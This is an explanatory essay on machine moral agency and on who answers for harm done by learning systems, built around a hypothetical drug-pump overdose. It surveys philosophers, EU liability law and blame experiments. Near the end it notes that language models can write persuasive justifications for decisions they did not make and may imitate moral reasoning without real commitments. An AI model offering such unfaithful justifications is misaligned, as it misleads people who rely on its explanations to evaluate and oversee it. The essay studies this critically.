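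Early on 24 May 1987, Ken Parks drove to his mother-in-law's house and killed her, apparently while asleep, and a jury acquitted him. Hatcher opens *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* with this case and argues that people can be blameworthy only for responding to a reason they are conscious of. But if Parks was asleep, he probably couldn't use what he knew about who she was or what he was doing to her, so he lacked more than feelings. His case may therefore show only that blame requires access consciousness, which Semler already accepts.

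**Moral concepts.** A person can understand what sandpaper is without having touched any. Semler argues that a robot could similarly understand pain without feeling it. Although the feeling seems essential to understanding pain, she says we already use a concept that doesn't involve feeling it when we think about someone else's pain. Her robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

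Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He describes a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. He says she can't grasp why blue is calming, because that depends on how blue looks, and that an agent without moral emotions likewise can't fully grasp "morally wrong". Semler answers that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even the neuroscience that explains it. The woman may be missing something about colour, but Semler thinks it would be excessive to say she has no concept of it.

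**Responsiveness to moral reasons.** Semler distinguishes three abilities: noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and acting on that reason. The last two depend on the first. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that won't. If he notices the bystander but doesn't count the injury against the short route, he exercises only the first ability. An agent with all three would take the long way, but would switch to the short way if the bystander left.

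Véliz thinks the agent must also feel the pull of the reason. Semler accepts that people often decide this way but denies that they have to. If we learned that someone's careful decisions had involved no feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had ignored the reasons for them. Feelings can also lead people to act wrongly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they can't be frightened or frustrated.

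**Moral understanding.** An agent could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without knowing why the rules are there. Semler describes what it would lack using the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, none of which obviously requires feeling. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, put that explanation in their own words, work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and do the same for similar cases.

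Some philosophers say that moral agency requires empathy. Elisa Aaltola argues that psychopaths are good at representing what others feel but don't share the feeling, and that moral agency requires sharing it. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that defects in their self-control, rather than a lack of empathy, may explain what is wrong with them. She also points out that moral understanding extends beyond experience. For example, people understand why it would be wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus.

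The people in her examples have all felt *something*, though, and that is all Véliz requires. Semler asks why a little experience of pain should make such a difference to understanding morality as a whole. She describes a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She doesn't see why its inability to feel the victim's pain should stop us from holding it responsible.

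One possible answer is that the zombie has to take too much on trust. It can explain that hitting people is wrong because it hurts them. If asked why being hurt is bad, it can say that people badly want the pain to stop, but people also badly want their team to win. The zombie could learn that people will give up far more to avoid pain, but it might still have to take their word that pain is bad in itself, which anyone who has had toothache already knows.

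That is the kind of explanation Semler says her opponents need to give, but it does not prove that consciousness is necessary. The zombie might need no such help to understand why taking the larger share is unfair, and it is hard to say how much of morality an agent can accept on trust and still understand the rest.

### Two objections and some later work

Semler considers the objection that an agent without feelings would have no motive to be moral, since people often help because it feels good or because they would feel guilty if they didn't. She replies that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure. If some people help others simply because it is right, a feeling isn't the only possible motive. Her robot could want others to do well, and it might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

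Véliz would probably not accept that the robot wants anything. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally and that sentiments must provide the motivation. Semler can agree that beliefs aren't enough, because she also attributes desires to the robot. They disagree about whether a state that functions like a desire but involves no feeling is a desire.

The other objection is that Semler has weakened the notion of moral agency. She answers that her robot meets a demanding definition, since it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Anyone who says that only conscious actions count has to explain why, and may have to accept that people aren't acting as moral agents whenever they act without conscious thought. She admits that she won't persuade philosophers who, like P. F. Strawson, base responsibility on emotions such as resentment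 and gratitude. She concludes only that she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

In a follow-up, *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025), Semler supposes that engineers have built artificial moral agents without consciousness, and argues that humans should still make some decisions. Such agents would differ from us in moral status and in what they feel, and she thinks these differences matter for relationships and responsibility. So even if she is right about moral agency, we would still need to decide whether a robot should sentence a criminal.

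Other recent work mostly avoids the dispute. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists her among many philosophers who don't tie agency, welfare or rights to sentience, but covers only AI systems that feel nothing. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that people can attribute a morality of its own to an AI system, in a social sense, without first deciding whether the system is conscious. It leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness.

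### Gudmunsen's different doubt

Gudmunsen agrees with Semler that moral agents needn't be conscious, and he thinks many artificial systems already have intentional states. He still doubts that any existing system is a moral agent. A moral agent has to respond adequately to moral reasons, and it has to be autonomous, because otherwise it isn't responsible for its responses. He argues that artificial agents normally can't meet both requirements.

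Gudmunsen accepts that engineers could in principle build a machine that responds to moral reasons, but he argues that it would typically rely on moral deference, accepting someone else's moral judgement in place of its own. A nurse who refuses to give a dangerous dose only because it is listed as wrong in the handbook has made the right decision, but whoever wrote the handbook did most of the thinking behind it. Gudmunsen also argues that designed systems generally lack autonomy because of how they got their values, although he allows that some special kinds of design might avoid this.

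His solution is to let artificial agents evolve. Researchers in the field of artificial life already create simple digital organisms, and he thinks their descendants could develop values that nobody chose for them. Even if they weren't moral agents, they might offer a nonhuman point of view. He wants one because he thinks consulting more people can't rid us of the biases all humans share, and he compares the attempt to drying yourself with a wet towel.

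The worry about deference is persuasive, especially for an agent that has to be told that pain is bad. But evolution is an odd remedy for a lack of autonomy, because it gave people their fear of heights and their fondness for their own children without their choosing, much as an engineer sets a controller's target. Unlike evolution, a designer has intentions, which would matter if she kept interfering. If she left the system alone for twenty years to revise its values, it is harder to see why its origin should still count against it. Children also take most of their early morality from their parents, and nobody thinks this makes them permanently unable to answer for themselves.

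### What each view implies about the controller

Each of these philosophers would withhold some of the usual judgements about the overdose the controller gave. The table covers an ordinary controller with a target for the pain score, no feelings and no moral concepts.

| Philosopher | Judgement withheld | What the controller lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arpaly | Motive, responsibility | Any response to the man's pain as opposed to his score |
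| Rowlands | Motive, responsibility | Moral emotions |
| Himma | Act, motive, responsibility | Consciousness, and so deliberation |
| Véliz | Motive, responsibility, and probably act | Sentience, and so values |
| Semler | Act, motive, responsibility | Moral concepts and understanding, but not consciousness |
| Gudmunsen | Responsibility, and motive in this case | Autonomy and a grasp of moral reasons |

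Withholding judgement about the motive here means saying that the controller's reason was neither morally good nor bad. The controller may still have had a reason in the weaker sense that a target and an estimate explain the dose.

The philosophers would disagree more about a controller that had moral concepts, understood why overdoses are wrong and could change its mind, but had no feelings. Semler could say that it did wrong and was to blame. Himma and Véliz would still say that it could not be to blame, and Gudmunsen would want to know where its values came from.

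None of them has reason to doubt that the man's death was bad. Their conditions concern what the source of an outcome felt, understood or could control, and the death was bad for the man regardless of those things. The same applies to good outcomes. If the controller had given the right dose every night for a year, it would have spared the man a great deal of pain, even if it deserved no more praise than Kant's shopkeeper.

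## Who answers for harm done by something that cannot be responsible

People hold a man responsible if he burns his house down with a candle, but they blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses this example to show how people usually divide responsibility for the things they use. Users learn what to expect from the manual or, with a candle, from common knowledge. They are responsible for what happens when the thing behaves as expected, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

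Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what they will do. He calls the result a responsibility gap. The overdose seems to be a good example, because the pump controller doesn't understand right and wrong and so can't answer for the man's death. Nobody told it to give him 100 mg, either.

### The argument for a gap

One of Matthias's cases is an office tower lift that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves very expensive. The manufacturer can point out that the lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error also must make some errors, so this one isn't an ordinary manufacturing fault.

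In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. If a pilot did this, it would be a war crime. But the programmers couldn't predict what the aircraft would do once it had learned from experience, and the commanding officer didn't choose the target. Sparrow thinks a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

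Both writers rely on roughly this argument:

1. The machine can't be responsible for the harm it causes.
2. Nobody could foresee or control what the machine did.
3. People are responsible only for what they could foresee or control.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

Matthias and Sparrow both accept that sometimes no one is responsible for an accident. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and her radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, she isn't responsible, and society bears the cost. Both worry that learning machines will make such cases normal.

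### Whether the machine could answer for itself

Sparrow argues that a machine could be responsible only if it were a fit target for punishment. We could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us, so that if we later found it innocent, we would think we had done it a serious wrong. A machine like that would be a moral patient, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put someone's life at risk.

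This seems too strict, because punishment is only the harshest response to wrongdoing. Semler's robot without feelings could explain what it had done wrong and offer to make amends, which is a large part of answering for something. But the pump controller can't do these things either, so the claim that it isn't responsible doesn't depend on Sparrow's view of punishment.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can include new kinds of technological entity. But if holding the controller responsible only means restricting or disconnecting it, as in the scheme of censure Floridi and Sanders suggest, that won't satisfy anyone who wanted to know who was to blame.

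### What people could foresee and control

People can foresee that something will happen without knowing when, or to whom. Suppose tests show that one dose in 50,000 is dangerously high, and the hospital gives 200,000 doses a year. The hospital should expect about four dangerous doses a year, even though nobody foresaw that the controller would give this man 100 mg on this night.

Matthias dismisses figures like these in a footnote because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. He is right that they don't, but an engineer whose pump set each dose by coin toss would still be to blame, even though she couldn't predict any particular dose.

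Control is similar. Nobody controlled the calculation that produced the 100 mg figure, but the hospital could have left dosing to the nurses, and the manufacturer could have built in a limit of 20 mg. An engineer can set such a limit without understanding how the controller learns.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also argues that the people in charge have more control than the argument implies. On his account, roughly, a commander controls an outcome if it would reliably happen when she gave a certain order and wouldn't happen otherwise. She doesn't have to direct each step in between. This account works well when a weapon is likely to do harm. It less clearly covers a rare overdose, since switching on the controller hardly ever leads to one. The hospital did reliably control whether its patients faced that risk.

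Sparrow accepts part of this. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for the shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow thinks an officer could also be responsible for harm done by a weapon that was merely unpredictable. The responsibility gap appears only when a weapon really chooses its own targets because, in his view, nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does.

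A person can be responsible for harm that someone else chose to do. If a man hires a killer, both are responsible for the murder, although the killer made up his own mind. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also seems to count against him. He says that they are too young to be responsible for the civilians they kill, and that their commanders don't fully control them, so nobody is responsible. But most people would hold the commanders responsible for a great deal, and recruiting children under 15 is a war crime.

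The controller is more like artillery than like a child soldier. It doesn't choose its own ends, so by Sparrow's reasoning the people who put it to work can still be responsible for its mistakes.

A machine can even make it easier to find out who was at fault. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while AI systems can record the information they processed and the options they rejected. The pump's records might show that it had given someone 60 mg a week earlier and that the ward manager had ignored the alarm.

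### Handing over a decision

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, focuses on cases where nobody was careless. In one, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adapt to each person's preferences. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped develop the robots. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

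Porter accepts that nobody could have foreseen or controlled the injury, but she rejects the claim that people are responsible only for what they could foresee or control. She holds that the injury is attributable to everyone who chose to delegate the task to the robot, including the staff who used it and the people who designed and approved it. This means it is fair to ask whether they deserve blame. They do if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the robot's purpose wasn't good enough to justify the risk.

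Something similar is true of a drunk driver, who may be unable to stop in time but is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink and drive. However, the driver was already doing wrong when he set off, while the manager of the care home may have done nothing wrong. If so, on Porter's account, there are people who owe Tom an explanation, but nobody is to blame.

Whether that closes the gap depends on which gap is meant. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several, including one where nobody is culpable and one where nobody can explain to the people affected what happened. The care home can close the second by investigating the accident properly and telling Tom what it finds, even if nobody is culpable.

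### When there is nobody to blame

Suppose tired nurses used to cause six dangerous overdoses a year and the controller causes four. Everyone tested it carefully, and nobody could have made it safer with what they knew at the time. If one of the four patients dies, there may be nobody to blame, just as nobody would be to blame for a tremor.

Machines give us a reason to worry about responsibility gaps that natural disasters don't, because people can buy a machine to avoid blame. A hospital could buy a drug-dosing controller partly so that no member of staff would ever have to take the blame for an overdose. If that is why it bought the controller, we have a reason to blame the hospital.

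Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever a machine does. The hospital's medical director, for example, might sign such an agreement before anyone switched on the controller. The family would then have someone to confront, and the director would have a strong reason to ask hard questions about testing. But promising to take the blame can't make her deserve it. If she did everything properly, she would owe the family whatever she had promised, but it would be a mistake to think of her as a killer.

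Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who has to decide which of two patients gets the last bed may feel terrible about it for years, whatever she decides. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare her that. The idea is attractive if the patients have equally good claims. But if the machine follows a rule, such as giving the bed to whoever would gain more years, somebody had to choose the rule, and that person may feel terrible instead.

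Kiener (2025) thinks the usual problem is that many people are responsible for the harm AI causes, rather than no one. For the overdose, they might include an engineer, a tester, a regulator, the manager who bought the pump and the nurse who switched it on. This view seems closer to what most inquiries find. The danger is that each person will blame the others and nobody will do anything about the harm.

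### Machines as part of what people do

Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that a machine can have moral importance even if responsibility belongs to people. In her view, computers can't be moral agents because they don't form intentions freely, but they are still "moral entities". They differ from rocks or rivers because people design them to respond in certain ways to what happens to them, and they stay ready to do so when those people are no longer there.

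Her clearest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded when the child stepped on it. Treating the death like one caused by a rockfall would leave out most of what made it happen.

Johnson thinks that the designer, the artefact and the user act together whenever someone uses a machine, and that we should evaluate all three. The same applies to a program that learns. If its designer and user don't know exactly what it will do, that only means they are doing something risky and should be careful.

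This is a good answer to a manufacturer who says "the machine did it", but it doesn't tell us how to divide the blame. Johnson also exaggerates when she says that the three act as one. The soldiers at least knew what a mine was for, but the nurse who switched on the controller had never met the engineer and wanted only to relieve the man's pain.

Brey calls an artefact such as a speed bump a "moral factor", meaning anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or how people behave. He objects to calling artefacts moral agents because we can't treat them as we treat people. We can argue with a driver who goes too fast, but the only way to change what a speed bump does is to rebuild it or dig it up. A factor is positive if it helps to uphold a moral principle and negative if it works against one. It is intentional if someone meant it to have that effect. A speed bump is intentional because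 someone built it to slow traffic, while a pothole that happens to slow traffic is not.

If the principle is that patients should be safe, the pump cases include factors of each kind.

| Factor | Positive or negative | Intentional or accidental |
|---|---|---|
| A 20 mg limit on the pump | Positive | Intentional |
| A power cut that stops an overdose | Positive | Accidental |
| The murderous nurse | Negative | Intentional |
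| The controller that gives 100 mg | Negative | Accidental |
| The tremor | Negative | Accidental |

The same description fits the controller and the tremor, so it takes little to be a moral factor. Brey says that only human beings bear responsibility, and he doesn't mean the term to settle who is to blame. To supplement the ethics of individual conduct, he proposes "structural ethics", the study of how people and things together produce good and bad results. Investigators taking this approach to the overdose would ask why there was no dose limit, where the call button was and how many patients each nurse had. They could recommend changes to all of these even if everyone on the ward had behaved perfectly.

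### Harm from many innocent acts

Sometimes harm results from many actions, none of which was wrong. Suppose a software company removes a safety check from its controller because every pump that uses the controller has a built-in dose limit of 20 mg. In the same month, the pump manufacturer removes the built-in limit because every controller on the market has a safety check. Both companies relied on information that was accurate when they checked it. Either change alone would have been harmless, but together they allow a dose of 100 mg.

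In *Faultless responsibility*, Luciano Floridi (2016) proposes that everyone who helped cause the harm in cases like this should, by default, be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. The default can be overridden. His proposal is partly inspired by backpropagation, a method of training neural networks that passes an error back through the network so that each connection can be adjusted. Holding every contributor responsible is similarly meant to make all of them change what they do. They also need to know the rule in advance. If the two companies had known it, each would have had good reason to call the other before removing anything.

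This is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it is hard to accept as an account of moral responsibility, because "fully responsible" suggests blame and neither company did anything blameworthy. It would be more natural to say that both have a duty to help put things right. Floridi would also need to say which contributions count, since the overdose couldn't have happened without the electricity company either.

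### Whether a machine could be responsible as a company is

People often blame a company for something, and they don't always mean that some individual in it is to blame. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that an organisation can be an agent whose judgements differ from those of its members.

Suppose a hospital's rule is to install a controller only if it is well tested and the staff know how to use it. Three committee members vote.

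| | Well tested? | Staff trained? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes directly on whether to install the controller, it rejects it. If it votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it approves the controller, even though two of the three members oppose installing it. Suppose the hospital uses the second method and the controller kills someone. Bob and Carol can fairly say that they were against installing it, but it would be odd for the hospital to deny that the decision was its own.

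In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) asks whether machines, like companies, could be responsible for harm. People create both to pursue goals, and both can work out for themselves how to achieve them. He says a responsible agent must control what it does, do it intentionally, and know what harm will follow. A company can meet these conditions through its policies, budgets and voting procedures.

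Courtenage argues that a machine lacks the control that responsibility requires. Its designers determined the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so it is like a person whom someone has secretly manipulated into wanting something. He thinks a company can escape the influence of its founders' design because it acts through human members who can make free choices. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its design was general enough to leave it sufficient freedom.

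This has the same weakness as Gudmunsen's worry about designed values, since nobody chooses their upbringing either. A simpler reason to treat the hospital and the controller differently is that the hospital has staff who can understand a complaint, discuss whether it is justified and change the rules because of it. The controller can do none of this, no matter how freely it acquired its target for the man's pain.

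### Liability without a guilty mind

Courts have long had to deal with harm from things that can't be guilty. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, with a few exceptions, however carefully he locked the cage and whether or not the tiger meant any harm. The keeper of a dog is similarly liable only in narrower circumstances, roughly when he knew that it had a dangerous characteristic that dogs don't normally have, or have only at certain times.

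In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge AI programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care. Many laws make liability depend on intent, so a company might otherwise avoid liability by using a program that has no intentions. The people and companies who design and use the programs would have to meet these standards, because the programs act on their behalf.

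Ayres and Balkin give the example of American defamation law, which protects people who make honest mistakes when they criticise public figures, since otherwise people might be afraid to speak. A program can't be afraid and has no freedom of speech to lose, so they think a program that produces false accusations is more like a badly designed product than a careless journalist. On their approach, a court could decide the pump case by asking whether a reasonably careful company would have let the controller give 100 mg, without settling whether the controller acts or has motives.

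Product liability can go further and make a manufacturer pay even if it took reasonable care. The European Union's new Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into their own law. Older products remain under rules based on a 1985 directive.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires, and courts deciding this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So the maker of a learning pump couldn't escape liability simply by pointing out, as Matthias's lift manufacturer does, that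 the machine had changed its own settings.

The family would still have to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect killed him. Proving this could be hard with a learning system, so courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the family can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

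Manufacturers also have some defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states can exclude this defence in some cases, but where it applies, it may leave a small gap in liability. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Matthias's executive couldn't use it to claim for his missed meeting.

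Somebody has to bear the cost, and the company chose to sell the pump and profits from it, though making a careful company pay may seem unfair. The company can also spread the cost, which the man's family can't do. If it pays £500,000 to one family and sells 10,000 pumps, it can recover the money by adding £50 to the price of each.

### Who answers for the overdose

If the new directive covers the pump, who is to blame for the man's death and who has to pay will depend on what the inquiry finds.

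| What the inquiry finds | Who may be to blame | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer never tested the controller on high pain scores | The engineer, and any manager who allowed it | The manufacturer |
| The hospital switched off the dose limit because of false alarms | Whoever made that decision | The hospital |
| A nurse saw the dose and did nothing | The nurse | The hospital, as her employer |
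| Everyone took care, but the controller learned a dangerous rule | Perhaps nobody | The manufacturer, unless it has a defence |
| A tremor moved the dial on a properly secured pump | Nobody | Perhaps nobody |

Only the last two rows describe anything like a responsibility gap. If the controller learned a dangerous rule despite everyone's care, the family can expect an explanation and probably some money. They may still feel that somebody should be ashamed, but if nobody did anything wrong, nobody has a reason to be. They can still insist that the manufacturer correct the rule in every other pump it has sold. If the manufacturer knows about the rule and doesn't correct it, the next death the rule causes will be the manufacturer's fault.

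## How to judge the behaviour of machines

Psychologists who study how people judge machines often give participants two versions of the same story, one about a person and one about a machine, and compare the judgments. The judgments usually differ, which suggests that people care about more than what happened, but people don't always judge the machine more harshly.

### A repairman and a robot

In 2015, Bertram Malle and his colleagues published two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They adapted the trolley problem to a mine, where a train has lost its brakes. The four miners on board will die unless somebody switches the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner. Some participants read that a repairman was at the switch, and others read that a repair robot was. Scheutz and Malle explain that this design shows where people's expectations of humans and robots match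 or differ.

Participants expected the robot more strongly than they expected the man to divert the train, sacrificing one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing. They generally thought the man was allowed to divert the train, yet they blamed him more for diverting it than for leaving it alone. Malle and Scheutz found the same pattern in three further studies, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* The pattern appeared when the robot in the picture looked mechanical, but not when it looked human.

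The results extend beyond Americans. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared participants in Japan and the United States. The two groups differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents and in what they expected robots to do, but both blamed robots more when they failed to intervene.

This may be because people can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to pull it. They may treat the repairman's horror as a partial excuse that a robot doesn't have. But the lack of an excuse matters only if the robot could be to blame.

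People can judge an act by the same rule whether a machine or a person did it, and still assign responsibility differently. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz found signs of this in *AI in the Sky*, in three studies of a national security dilemma. Participants seemed to apply the same norms to artificial agents as to humans, but assigned them different amounts of blame.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, covers a much wider range of cases, including discrimination and a tsunami warning system that fails. Participants read about either a person or a machine doing the same thing. The main conclusion is that people judge other people more by their intentions and machines more by their outcomes. They therefore tend to judge a machine more harshly for an accident, and a person more harshly when the harm looks deliberate. If the pattern holds on a hospital ward, people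 will be harder on the pump controller than on the careless nurse, and harder on the murderous nurse than on the controller, even though all three give the same 100 mg dose.

### When a person and a machine share the driving

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies, with about 3,900 participants in total, on how people divide blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. In the stories, a car kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers while a second driver watches and can take over, and either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame on a scale up to 100.

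In some stories, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. People mostly blamed the driver who had made the mistake. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made little difference.

In other stories, both drivers made a mistake: the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. In these stories, the human got about 17 points more than the machine in each of the first two studies. The gap was much smaller in some later studies, at under 4 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and five, and under 3 points in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. There is good evidence that the gap exists, but not that it is usually large.

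After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in 2016, killing its occupant, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence for it. Awad and Levine worry that if juries also concentrate on the human, manufacturers may have too little reason to fix their cars. They suggest that national safety rules may be a better way to set the standard.

The participants may not have been unfair, though. In the first study, a machine got 57 points as the main driver with a human backup and 68 when it filled both roles. The researchers point out that the behaviour was the same in both stories, but a machine that fills both roles has made both mistakes, which seems a good reason to blame it more. The second study is harder to explain this way, because a machine that drove alone made only one mistake and still got 76 points, compared with 60 when it was the main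 driver and a human was supposed to be watching.

### What the experiments leave open

Medieval French courts tried and hanged pigs for killing children. These trials are good evidence that people blamed pigs, but they don't show that any pig deserved blame. Similarly, a survey can show that most people blame a robot for doing nothing about a runaway train, but the robot may be no more to blame than the train.

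Blame scores for machines are also hard to interpret. A participant who gives a machine 57 points may mean that it helped to cause the death, or that the manufacturer should have done better. Awad and Levine asked some participants about the car and others about the company that designed it, and combined the answers, even though someone who blames the company doesn't necessarily blame the car.

The findings would be hard to follow as advice in any case. People blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing in the mine, but blamed the automated car less than the human when neither avoided the pedestrian. A hospital that wanted to treat its pump as the public would treat it would first have to work out whether people saw the pump's case as more like the robot's or the car's.

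The experiments are more useful for exposing judgements that people would reject on reflection. Few people would defend the principle that a robot deserves less blame for letting four miners die if it has a human-looking face. The results also suggest that patients' families may be quick to blame the nurse who was working with the controller. If she had no realistic chance of noticing the dose, the hospital should say so early.

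### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Anyone deciding whether to use a machine needs to know what they can find out about it. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts machines by how much ethics goes into what they do. The last column of the table lists suggested checks for each kind.

| Kind | What makes it one | Example | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its behaviour does good or harm | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | What happens to the people it affects |
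| Implicit ethical agent | Its design includes a safeguard | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | Whether the safeguard works |
| Explicit ethical agent | It uses ethical information to work out what should be done | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories | Its decisions in many cases, and its reasons for them |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | An ordinary adult | Disputed |

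The pump controller is an ethical impact agent. If the manufacturer adds a 20 mg limit, the controller also becomes an implicit ethical agent, although the limit does not give it any more understanding of overdoses.

An impact agent can go from good to bad without changing. Moor imagines a program that stores only the last two digits of each year. It compares dates correctly until 2000, which it treats as earlier than 1999. A hospital that tested the controller only on adults would face a similar problem when it opened a children's ward.

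Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, accept these four levels but think it makes little sense to call something an agent just because it has effects, since a kettle that can burn your hand would qualify. They also divide explicit ethical agents into those that can handle one kind of problem and those that can handle almost any. Their example of the first is a car that can't avoid a crash, so it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. It does this to maximise total happiness, which is supposedly the right thing to do. Formosa and Ryan thought engineers could probably already build a simple version.

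Suppose a second car also swerves towards the smaller group, but its manufacturer chose this rule because its insurer pays out for each person hit. The two cars might make the same calculation and steer the same way. If the only difference is that the word "happiness" appears in one car's code, it is hard to see why that car acts from ethics and the other doesn't. The difference would be real if it changed what the cars did in some other case. For example, the first car might treat killing one person as worse than bruising two, while the second still counted only the number of people hit.

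Moor recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents, because implicit ones can do too little and full ones may never exist. He also distinguishes whether a machine can make a decision well from whether we should let it. A robot might be very good at choosing someone's next meal, but that person could still reasonably prefer to choose it themselves.

### Comparing machines with people

One way to test whether a machine makes good moral decisions is to compare it with people. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A moral version could limit the conversation to right and wrong. But Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser pointed out in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) that this would test how well a machine talks about morality rather than how well it behaves.

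"Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" proposes a comparative moral Turing test. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine actually did, with any clues to their identity removed, and says which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the human.

Suppose judges read 100 pairs of actions from a hospital ward, one by a machine and one by a nurse, and pick the less moral action in each pair. They pick the machine's action in 40 pairs and the nurse's in 60, so the machine passes. But the nurse's 60 lapses were all minor, such as being rude to a visitor, while one of the machine's 40 was a fatal overdose. The test counts every pair equally, so it gives the overdose the same weight as the rudeness.

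Allen and his co-authors saw that a machine could pass even if some of its actions were clearly worse than a person's. They considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must never do worse than the person in any pair. That rule would catch the overdose, but it would also fail a machine that was better than the nurse in 99 pairs and slightly ruder in the other. They also recognised that ordinary human behaviour may be too low a standard, since we tolerate much in each other that we would not deliberately build into a machine.

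The test also reveals little about motives. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business, would do very well in it.

Moor prefers to ask the machine to justify its decisions, because people disagree so much about ethics that comparing decisions may not settle much. He says that if its justifications are as persuasive as those of people who are good at making ethical decisions, we have evidence that it is competent in that area. He wrote this in 2009, when few machines could justify anything. A language model can now write a persuasive case for almost any decision, including one it didn't make. Its justification is evidence about the decision only if the considerations it mentions affected the decision.

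### Good answers and the right considerations

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) explains moral performance as producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A test that measures only outputs has what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, because a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments.

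People, like machines, can do the right thing for an irrelevant reason. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, someone gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The charity gets just as much as it would from a donor who cared that people were dying, but this donor might give nothing if most doctors had blue eyes.

Suppose a hospital tests two advisory programs on 100 questions about pain relief, and a panel of doctors finds 95 of each program's answers acceptable. The hospital then rewords every question without changing anything that matters morally, for example from "The patient wants another dose" to "Another dose is what the patient would like". The first program now gets 94 acceptable answers, and the second gets 70.

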